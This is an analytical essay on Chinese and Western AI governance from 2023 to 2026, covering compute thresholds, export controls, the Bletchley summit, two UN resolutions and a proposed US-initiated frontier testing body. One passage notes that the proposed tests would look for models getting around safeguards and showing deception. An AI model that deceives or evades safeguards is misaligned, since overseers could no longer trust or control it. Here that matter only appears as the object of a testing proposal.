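Western supporters of regulating AI through compute have also worried about who would gain from it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concedes that such rules could "prop up the powerful" and concentrate power. The argument that thresholds protect incumbents has at least three versions, based on compliance costs, influence over rules, and export controls. All three fit easily with Chinese writing on discourse power, but no named Chinese author seems to have applied any of them to compute thresholds specifically. The closest Chinese texts discuss American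 technology policy in general or repeat what American critics said.

#### Compliance costs

Like a licence, the duties above a threshold cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If the threshold never moves, today's leading companies pay these costs while they are rich, and the companies that follow pay them later with less money. The Laoyaoba article gave Chinese readers a similar argument from the American venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. He said that limits on compute rested on the mistaken belief that only a few big companies would build the most capable models, so governments could impose burdensome requirements on them.

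At first the thresholds did little to keep newcomers out, because they mostly burdened the leading developers. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that the largest models of the day all fell below the American line but above the European one. Only the European rule therefore affected existing models, and those belonged to the leaders. DeepSeek, a follower, avoided the EU's systemic-risk duties with V3. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, defended the 10^26 line by arguing that it excluded many models with no evident ability to cause serious harm.

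The argument will grow stronger as more models cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. By then the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover many companies that are not considered leaders. Heim and Koessler foresaw this and gave it as a reason to raise thresholds over time.

DeepSeek's costs indicate how small these companies could be. V3's chip time would have cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million and a run of 10^26 about $170 million. A few million dollars of testing and legal work would be a minor expense for a company that can afford the larger run, but a serious one for a company that can barely afford the smaller. The compliance argument is therefore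 stronger against the EU's lower threshold than against California's.

The threshold matters especially for open-weight developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones. The AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some documentation duties, but not if they count as a systemic risk. An open-weight developer whose model crosses the threshold therefore takes on new duties and loses the exemption at the same time.

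Regulators could avoid most of this by raising the threshold or tying it to the largest training run so far. The Commission can amend its threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

#### Influence over the rules

A company that counts as "frontier" may also get to help write the rules, and the way compute is measured offers some evidence of this. Heim and Koessler recommend measuring training compute by the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 for developers of frontier models. The companies most likely to cross the threshold therefore helped decide how to measure compute. Their method may well be the best available, and outsiders can check its arithmetic, as the DeepSeek example shows. But a Chinese standards official would recognise the pattern, because whoever supplies the first draft in a standards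 body also has an advantage.

The laws themselves give no such privilege. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must test it and report on it, but gets no vote on what those duties should be. When the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models, it invited hundreds of participants, including universities and campaign groups that had never trained a large model. Developers with frontier status do not always have influence, either. DeepSeek V4 is on Sexton's list, but nobody in Washington sought DeepSeek's advice as a result.

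The shift from compute thresholds to classified tests is more troubling from a Chinese point of view. With a published threshold, DeepSeek or any other developer can quickly work out whether a model is covered. Under Executive Order 14409, American security agencies choose the tests and keep them secret, partly for the good reason that publishing a list of cyberattack exercises would help attackers. Secrecy gives those agencies far more say over which models count as "frontier" than they had under a published threshold. The immediate effects are limited because the review is voluntary and the developers invited to take part are mostly American.

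#### From safety report to export licence

The best evidence concerns export controls. The 2023 order required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models above the same threshold on a sufficiently powerful cluster. Fifteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, used the threshold for export licences. It announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that companies would need a licence to send the weights of closed models above 10^26 FLOP to most countries.

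In the statement, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was open about the rule's strategic purpose, saying it "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The main exemption from the licence depended on where a company had its headquarters. American and allied companies could use their models abroad without a licence, except in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. If safety practice had been the only concern, a careful Brazilian company would have had as strong a claim to the exemption as an American one. A Chinese writer who said that Washington had turned this safety measure into a tool of rivalry would be largely right.

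National security was part of the American compute threshold from the start, so "reused" is not quite the right word. Biden based the original reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law about national defence, and introduced the provision on foreign cloud customers on the same day as the duty to report safety tests. This is harder to see in Chinese, which uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

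The export rule also had little direct effect on Chinese developers. It exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. If the rule had stayed in force, every improvement in Chinese open models would have exempted more American closed models, and Kimi K3 might have exempted several. The rule could have covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but hardly any of these would have reached 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

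The chip controls that began in October 2022, a year before Biden's order, did hurt Chinese developers. Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy those controls, and Washington stopped its sale to China in October 2023, the same month as the order. The November 2026 rule does not depend on a training threshold either. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop such companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Guancha.cn's introduction to its August 2026 interview with Cai Cuihong dates the American campaign against Chinese technology to the first Trump administration and its blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei, years before any compute threshold. By that account, the thresholds are at most a small part of the campaign,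 and Washington could drop them without giving up any of its aims.

### What a compute threshold misses

The technical objections come mostly from Western researchers. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in 2024 that existing thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) brings together her criticisms and others:

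- **Efficiency.** Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute, so a fixed number stands for a more capable model each year.
- **Thinking time.** A model can perform much better if it produces long chains of reasoning before answering, or many answers from which it picks the best. None of this adds to its training compute.
- **Distillation.** The practice of which Kratsios accused Moonshot can produce similar abilities for a fraction of the compute.
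- **Fine-tuning.** Further training can change what a model does while using less than 1 percent of the original compute.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they argue that better measures, such as direct tests of dangerous abilities, are much harder to make and mostly come too late, after the model exists. In the story Laoyaoba printed, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said the compute figure was generally agreed to be the best measure available. He suspected that some objectors wanted no regulation at all.

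Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖, 2026), China's main official expert on the subject, makes the point about efficiency without mentioning the thresholds. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, published in the Party journal *Qiushi*, he writes that scaling laws still broadly hold but that each increase in input now brings a smaller gain. He credits DeepSeek with reaching top performance at low cost through engineering and open source.

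If Yu is right, 10^25 FLOP is a poor guide to which models are powerful. But that would not help a Chinese complaint that thresholds favor incumbents, because the obvious remedies are a lower threshold or direct tests of capability, and either could have brought DeepSeek-V3 under the rules. A Chinese developer with few chips and skilled engineers does better under a crude compute threshold than under an accurate measure of capability. The complaints that thresholds are too easy to stay under and that they burden followers can't both be true of the same model.

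### Compute in Chinese proposals

Heim and Koessler report that the March 2024 draft law by Zhang Linghan's group of Chinese scholars also uses training compute as one of its criteria for "critical" AI. The Laoyaoba article says the Chinese government was considering using compute to decide which AI systems need safeguards. It names no official or document, and the reporter may have been referring to the scholars' draft.

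This is weak evidence about the government's intentions, but reasonable evidence that Chinese lawyers did not see a compute criterion as a Western trap. They could have borrowed the idea, since they were drafting after Biden's order and after EU negotiators had agreed on their law, but they were free to leave it out.

Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, which Beijing enforces, a provider must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These criteria can cover a small model with a large audience, but they exclude a huge model that a laboratory uses only internally. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to capture models that matter because many people rely on them. The Chinese test, however, concerns what users might read, say or organise. It binds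 Chinese companies far more heavily than foreign ones, most of which offer no such service in mainland China.

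## The Bletchley summit, China's own initiative and two UN resolutions, 2023 to 2024

On 18 October 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, Xi Jinping announced a Chinese plan for governing AI. Britain was about to hold a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and twelve days after Xi's announcement Biden signed the order that set the first American compute threshold. Over the following year, China, Britain and the United States each promoted the forum it preferred and the problem it thought most urgent, but they repeatedly endorsed one another's texts.

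### Eleven proposals from Beijing

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals. Many resemble the principles that governments had been adopting since 2019, such as protecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. The ministry also wants a testing system "based on AI risk levels", cooperation against misuse by terrorists, and AI that always remains under human control. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang notes that this language mirrors British and American proposals for testing models and managing risk.

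Other proposals reflect China's own grievances. Under these, anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Huang connects this to Chinese policymakers' worries after the release of ChatGPT. Read broadly, the clause would cover a foreign chatbot that gives Chinese users an account of Chinese history that their government objects to.

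The ministry also says every country, whatever its "size, strength, or social system", has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no government, but the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for a year and had tightened the rules the day before Xi spoke. In July, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council more bluntly that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony.

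China's preferred forum is the United Nations. The ministry supports discussions there on an international institution to govern AI, and wants developing countries to have more "representation and voice". Huang points out that developing countries have far more say at the UN than in the G7 or the OECD. Secretary-General António Guterres had also backed a UN agency for AI in June. Britain had used the UN too, calling the July meeting of the Security Council, its first on AI.

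Some of the proposals required China to give up very little. It was already the target of the export controls it condemned, and few governments object to equal rights. The call to share AI under open-source terms was more awkward because, as ChinaTalk's editor pointed out, China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open models.

Huang calls the timing of the plan striking and thinks it helped China set the tone before Bletchley. Five days after Xi's speech, Zhang Jun sent the plan's text to Guterres. The UN published it as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) on 30 October, the day Biden signed his order and the G7 released a code of conduct for AI developers. At Zhang's request, the UN circulated it under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, including sustainable development,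 biological weapons and cybercrime.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem that Beijing wanted to shape the agenda. It held the forum to mark ten years of the Belt and Road, and any member state can have a letter circulated at the UN without anyone endorsing it. Officials' use of the text is better evidence. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted by the Global Times, said that the initiative "draws up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making". According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, Gao Lin of the internet regulator proposed in the week of the British summit that the initiative be used as a guiding framework for standards. He was speaking to the information security committee that heard Wang Xiujun's remark about standards and discourse power in 2016.

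### A Shanghai view of the British plan

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government, published its own assessment, *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, that October. In it, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were trying to monopolise control of the rules. They list American arrangements with allies, including the AI Partnership for Defense, the AUKUS pact with Britain and Australia, and a technology council with the EU. They accuse Britain of planning an international AI regulator in London to control the discourse on AI rules. Their evidence is Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's remark about Britain and America consolidating their joint leadership in future technologies, which they think revealed more than he intended.

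Sunak had been quite open about wanting Britain to have the status of a host. In June 2023 he said he wanted it to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". But no global regulator was created in London. Britain set up a national institute to test models, the United States announced its own during the summit, and the next two summits took place in Seoul and Paris.

The report's Chinese and English versions describe power differently. In the Chinese version, Britain wants to control international *huayuquan* over AI rules, and developing countries lack *huayuquan*. The English version translates the word as "the international discourse" in the first case and "voice" in the second. The Chinese version also uses *zhudaoquan* (主导权), the power to lead or dominate, both for what Western governments are accused of trying to monopolise and for what China is urged to strive for. The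 English version translates the first as "dominance" and the second as "to gain the initiative". The translator may simply have wanted a smoother sentence, but English readers can't see that the authors want China to have the same power they object to Western governments seeking.

They were suspicious of Britain but not of the research on AI safety. They recommend effective supervision of AI systems at every stage, methods for understanding how a model reaches its decisions, and tests for hazardous capabilities. They also cite the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction without suggesting that any signatory had a hidden motive.

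They recommend that China use the UN as its main venue, speak for developing countries and "organically integrate" their positions with its own. This would raise the influence of both China and those countries, though it would also let Beijing decide how far their positions agree. They also advise China to hold separate dialogues with the United States and Britain on AI safety and stability.

### China at Bletchley Park

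The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Sunak had invited China over the objections of some in his party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who told the opening session that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI. That line came from the initiative Xi had announced two weeks before.

China then joined 27 other countries and the EU in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories placed the gravest dangers at the "frontier", among the most capable models, but set no compute threshold. They said harm could come from deliberate misuse, or from developers losing control of a model that does not do what humans intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the harm could be "serious,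 even catastrophic". They gave developers of these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing them, and encouraged openness about plans to reduce the dangers.

Much of this overlaps with the Chinese initiative, which also covers human control, misuse and testing by level of risk. The declaration lets each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, which China had long wanted. But it also covers catastrophic harm, which the Chinese initiative doesn't mention, and leaves out the initiative's points on export controls and a new UN institution. The Bletchley signatories welcomed international cooperation on AI to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms". By signing, China accepted a phrase that its own diplomats had left out of the initiative, which mentions only the "rights and interests of humanity".

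The second day gives better support to the Chinese complaint about exclusive groups. After the wider meeting had agreed on the dangers, Sunak met leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China. They began to settle who would measure those dangers, agreeing that states should help test new models before and after release. The governments were Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the EU took part as a body.

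China kept a place in the scientific work through its nominee to the advisory panel for Yoshua Bengio's "State of the Science" report. The British government announced the report in a written statement published by UK Parliament.

Chinese scholars disagreed about what the Bletchley summit had achieved. Zhang Dongdong, who teaches Marxism at Dalian Maritime University, wrote in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024), an article on Xi's global initiatives, that the declaration reflected an unprecedented consensus on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and he advised governments to build on it. He noted that some countries worry more about a long-term threat to human existence and others about discrimination, surveillance and leaks, which he attributed to different perceptions of risk.

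Gu Dengchen, Liu Ming and colleagues, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, took a similar view in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (2024), a consultation draft on China's approach to global AI governance. They thought the summits had made governments more aware that AI safety was urgent, and that preventing loss of control and misuse, the two dangers the Bletchley signatories named, had become the central international question. But they also warned regulators against treating possible risks as if they had already occurred, and concluded that failing to develop is the greatest *anquan* failure. Alibaba sells AI models, so it had a commercial reason to favour light rules, much as American firms did.

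### Two resolutions in New York

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States, in March 2024, and a second, drafted by China, in July.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development | Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence |
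| Date | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Main risk | AI built or used without adequate safeguards, leading to bias, false information, accidents and abuses of human rights | A widening gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot |
| Main remedy | Rules and safeguards, with testing before release | Training, shared technology and help for developing countries |
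| Role of development | The benefit that trustworthy AI should bring | The main purpose of the resolution |
| Most pointed clause | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Business conditions should be fair, open and non-discriminatory |
| Manner of adoption | Without a vote, not binding | Without a vote, not binding |

Both resolutions leave out military AI. The American drafters put sustainable development in the title of their resolution and listed the digital divide among the risks. The Chinese drafters adopted "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase from the title of Biden's order. The United States therefore had some discourse power even in Beijing's own resolution. Gu and colleagues nevertheless present the Chinese resolution as proof of China's leading role. They emphasise its support for the UN's central role and for developing countries' *fayanquan*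 (发言权), or right to speak, a much less ambiguous term than *huayuquan*.

When the General Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus, no government has asked for a vote, though some may dislike the text. The Assembly passes most of its resolutions this way because they bind nobody, and a government that objects to one passage can let it through or explain its reservations in a speech. Co-sponsorship is a slightly stronger signal than silence, because a government has to volunteer its name. The two resolutions are still hard to describe as rival norms, because neither requires a government to do something that the other forbids. Kenya, for example, could accept Chinese training for its engineers and also test a hiring system for bias before using it.

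The clauses that could have hurt the two powers had little effect. China had co-sponsored the call to stop using AI that violates human rights law, but continued its surveillance in Xinjiang. Huang had already noted a similar conflict with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, whose ban on mass surveillance would have covered China's own practices. The United States co-sponsored a call for non-discriminatory business conditions in July, then tightened its controls on chip sales to China in December. Each government probably thought the clause the other favoured would never bind it.

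The contest was therefore about which problem to put first and who would get credit for solving it. The order matters because officials have limited time and money. A UN programme that begins with the digital divide would pay for data centres and courses, and one that begins with safeguards would pay for testing and inspectors. But a programme can do both. A poor country with no one able to test a model needs training before it can run tests, so a good part of the Chinese agenda is a condition for the American one.

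### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods, became the next forum. At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link their institutes. Much the same group had met without China on the second day at Bletchley. China attended the Seoul ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined OpenAI and Google in signing voluntary safety commitments there.

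The United States called the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for November. Gao Longxu (2024) previewed it for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻*. He expected that if governments tested models in the same way, companies working in several countries would spend less on compliance, and the institutes could share data and expertise instead of duplicating work.

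He also predicted that the meeting would deepen the division into blocs. He wrote that the G7 countries had begun to form an alliance at Bletchley and Seoul, and that shared standards would turn it into an exclusive technical network. Members would share technology and information among themselves and examine outsiders more strictly. If the network attached different duties to different levels of risk, developers elsewhere would face longer procedures, and their governments would have to choose between the alliance's rules and their own.

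In the preview, Gao expected the attention paid to such summits to sharpen competition for discourse power (*huayuquan*) among all countries, not just Western ones. He thought governments would issue ethical codes and red lines with no means of enforcing them, and hold rival summits on the same topics. He called the result governance "involution" (*neijuan*), a popular Chinese term for competing ever harder to no purpose. The criticism could apply to Beijing's initiative as well, though Gao does not mention it. All nineteen works in his bibliography are in English, including a Carnegie Endowment paper on summit "pageantry", so Western analysts had already made part of his argument.

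The San Francisco meeting produced less than Gao had feared. Members agreed on a joint mission statement, promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and reported on a trial in which several institutes tested the same Meta model. They did not create a binding standard or an inspection regime, and test results become a trade barrier only if a government requires them by law. Gao was right that China would have no part in designing the tests. If buyers and regulators come to rely on them, Chinese developers will have to satisfy tests that others designed.

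The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. As with the Global Partnership on AI, "Western" describes them only loosely. Kenya also had no national safety institute, so China's lack of one does not fully explain its absence. Political trust probably mattered more. Members expected to discuss how models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and American officials had reason not to share such findings with a military rival. This would explain China's exclusion even if members had no plan to control AI rules, though from Beijing's point of view the effect was the same.

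China acquired a counterpart in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whereas the British institute sits inside a government department and hires its own testers. The association gave foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to and gave Chinese researchers a common name to use abroad, but it did not by itself make China a member of the network. Five months later Beijing proposed a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

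### Signing what one distrusts

Chinese analysts described Western AI diplomacy as a bid for hegemony while their government was signing the main agreement that diplomacy produced. This is partly because the analysts do not speak for the government, and the Shanghai report carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own. But the report also recommended taking part. It argued that rule-making was worthwhile despite the fierce competition, and that China could both turn its experience into international rules and learn from "advanced governance ideas."

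On this view, joining is a way to gain discourse power. A government that signs gets invited back, sees drafts early and can quote the text against its co-signatories. China had the advantage of writing the first draft of resolution 78/311. Its influence on the Bletchley declaration is harder to find. The passages on national circumstances and help for developing countries suited Beijing, but also India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which signed as well. Signing did not get China into the smaller meeting on testing the next day.

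The argument may also be impossible to disprove if it treats China's absence as evidence of exclusion and its presence as evidence of strategy. A more useful version would predict which texts China signs. So far China has accepted broad texts open to many states, including the Hague call to action, the Bletchley declaration and both resolutions, but has not joined the US declaration on military AI. But most governments sign broad promises that require little of them and avoid documents led by a rival. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

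Having signed the Bletchley declaration, China cannot easily dismiss misuse and loss of control as Western inventions. It can still say that Britain wanted prestige from hosting the summit, or that Washington chooses its partners to keep China out, because these claims concern motives and membership rather than the risks themselves. Zhang Dongdong takes both positions in one article. He accuses the United States of using AI governance to spread its values, win discourse power and contain China, and a few pages later he recommends the declaration as a basis for cooperation.

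## Western statements about writing the rules, and Chinese replies, to July 2026

Chinese writers who suspect Western motives, as Zhang does, can quote Western leaders. For more than a decade, presidents, prime ministers and commissioners have said publicly that they want to write the rules, first for trade and then for AI. Chinese scholars quote these statements less often than one might expect.

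### Five statements, 2015 to 2025

The precedent for these statements comes from trade. On 5 October 2015, when the United States and eleven other Pacific countries finished negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, President Obama said in a statement that "we can't let countries like China write the rules of the global economy" and that "we should write those rules". China took no part in the talks, and would have found the agreement's chapter on state-owned companies hard to accept.

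Congress never voted on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. The other eleven countries went ahead and suspended about twenty provisions that the United States had wanted. In September 2021, six years after Obama's statement, China applied to join, which would bind it to most of the rules Obama had wanted to write without it.

European leaders made the same claim about AI in gentler terms. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Margrethe Vestager, its vice-president for digital policy, said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms" and that setting the standards would keep it competitive. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament in September 2023 that the Act was already "a blueprint for the whole world" and that Europe and its partners should lead the way on a global framework.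 The Act binds companies that sell in the EU, but other governments do not have to follow it.

In a speech to technology executives in London in June 2023, Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He could offer a summit, a £100 million task force, and promises from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give British researchers early access to their models, but he had no way to make other countries accept a regulator in London.

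In his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden wrote that AI would require new global norms, which the US government "must maintain an active role in crafting". He gave the State Department 120 days to produce a strategy for promoting such norms, including shared definitions, at the UN, in the G7 and in technical bodies. The strategy was also to include guidance on dealing with competitors. The deadline fell a month after he left office.

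The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It opens by stating that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Wang Xiujun made a similar claim to China's standards committee in 2016, but with cause and effect reversed. A section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" accuses international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to press for approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", but it sets no deadline and places no duty on other governments.

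Of the five, the Action Plan gives a Chinese critic the best evidence, because it names China and describes work in the bodies where Chinese officials seek institutional discourse power. But it mostly favours fewer rules from those bodies, while Vestager and Sunak wanted more. All five statements were also meant to win support at home. Obama needed votes from a sceptical Congress, which gave him reason to make a trade agreement sound like a contest.

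### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7 met the heads of the main Western AI companies over lunch at their summit in Evian, France. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae stressed the need to address risks and build a "trustworthy" framework.

Demis Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with "the international democratic community", which leaves out China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman told them not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his. The quotations come from Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on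 AI safety* counts Amodei and Altman among those who wanted an American-led framework. In the quoted remark, Amodei asks only for one set of rules, though he separately wanted a binding American agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with power to block unsafe models.

Brookings called the companies' offer self-serving, since one rulebook is cheaper for them than seven, but advised the G7 to accept it with changes. It wanted governments and civil society included in the process, and penalties for those who ignored the results. Its model was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that fall short can be blacklisted, which discourages banks from dealing with them. Brookings does not mention that China joined the task force in 2007 and has since helped to write and enforce its rules.

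The G7 leaders did not set up a standards body at Evian. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, found that digital matters made up a smaller share of the summit's commitments than the 47 percent of the year before, partly because the leaders made so many others. The leaders also discussed access to American models, and one idea was to limit it to "trusted partners", according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026).

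### Hassabis's standards body

Four weeks later, on 14 July, Hassabis published a full plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It replaced "US-led" with "US-initiated" and dropped the word "democratic". It proposed a body funded mostly by AI companies and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that most of the board should be independent, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world. He mentioned no seats for foreign governments.

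The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and any model that scored above set levels would be "Frontier-class". Its maker would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its nationality and whether its models were open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Critics of compute thresholds had asked for this kind of capability test, and it would cover more Chinese models. It could have covered DeepSeek-V3, which the compute thresholds missed, and would very probably have covered Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month.

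Frontier Labs would at first voluntarily submit new models for testing "up to 30 days before release". The testers would look for dangerous capabilities in cyberattack and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, because developers learn to train for a test they know. The laboratories would help design the first tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them secret. Once the system had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States.

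The length of the review matters because a month is a long time in the AI industry. Hassabis's phrase "up to" 30 days sets a maximum, as does Trump's June order on voluntary reviews. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported it as "at least 30 days", which would let the testers take longer.

If the danger became serious enough, the body Hassabis proposes could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Competitors who privately agreed to slow down would risk breaking competition law, so a federally supervised body would clearly be useful here. But Hassabis gives this power only one clause and does not explain who would decide on a slowdown, how long it would last, or what would happen to a laboratory that refused.

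He wanted the body running by the end of the year and had already briefed the Trump administration, the other laboratories and European officials. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, in effect backed it too, since he preferred it to direct government control. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA.

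Critics mostly objected to Hassabis's choice of FINRA as a model. FINRA depends on the firms it polices, and a former head of enforcement there said its fines were too low. Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap". Google may have had its own interest in a slowdown, since a company that is behind loses less from one than a company that is ahead. Bloomberg had just reported that Google was holding back its newest large model because of weak results in coding.

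### How an American rule would become international

Hassabis expected the American body to provide "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", after which governments would reach a consensus on the most serious risks. He does not describe how this would happen, but it could happen in at least three ways.

The most direct route is the American market, because a foreign developer that wants American customers would have to pass, and would probably sell much the same model everywhere. This is the Brussels effect, with Washington setting the rules instead of Brussels. The effect is weaker for open-weight models, because Moonshot, for example, can publish K3's weights from Beijing without deploying anything in the United States. The burden would then fall on American cloud companies that offer the model. Hassabis wants open models covered but does not specify how.

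Other regulators might also rely on the American results to save work. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. A small country without its own testers would gain a good deal from this but lose some say over what counts as dangerous.

The third way is negotiation that starts from the American tests. The Chinese idea of institutional discourse power fits this case almost exactly, because delegates who joined later would be arguing over tests and passing marks that Americans had already chosen. Money-laundering standards spread this way, and China accepted them, but the body it joined could shut banks out of world finance. An AI testing body would have no comparable power over a Chinese laboratory with few American customers.

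As Kahn points out, none of the three covers models that a government builds for its own military or intelligence agencies. A Chinese or American military model would stay outside the system because nobody would need permission to sell it.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials had prepared their position before Evian. On 5 June the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). In Beijing on the day of the lunch, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a government white paper on global governance. He announced that China was speeding up preparations for WAICO, its planned AI organisation, and welcomed all parties to join (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026).

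At the same event Zhao Haibing, vice chair of China's top economic planning agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development" (Quartz, 2026). His description fits the talk of "trusted partners" well.

Wang, at least, made China's call for an organisation open to all before the G7 meeting, although ITPro describes it as coming afterwards. China Daily published his remarks online at 14:31 Beijing time, more than five hours before the lunch began. He was offering an alternative to the G7, and could not have been replying to what Hassabis said there.

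No Chinese official seems to have answered the July plan by name either. Three days after Hassabis published it, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). According to Kahn's summary, Xi argued for global collaboration on AI and against domination by one country, and offered Chinese technology and training to poorer nations. The speech was probably drafted before the plan was published, but it contradicts the plan's premise that the United States should go first.

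In these statements, the officials objected to who would lead and who could join, but not to testing powerful models before release, which China's 2023 initiative favours in principle.

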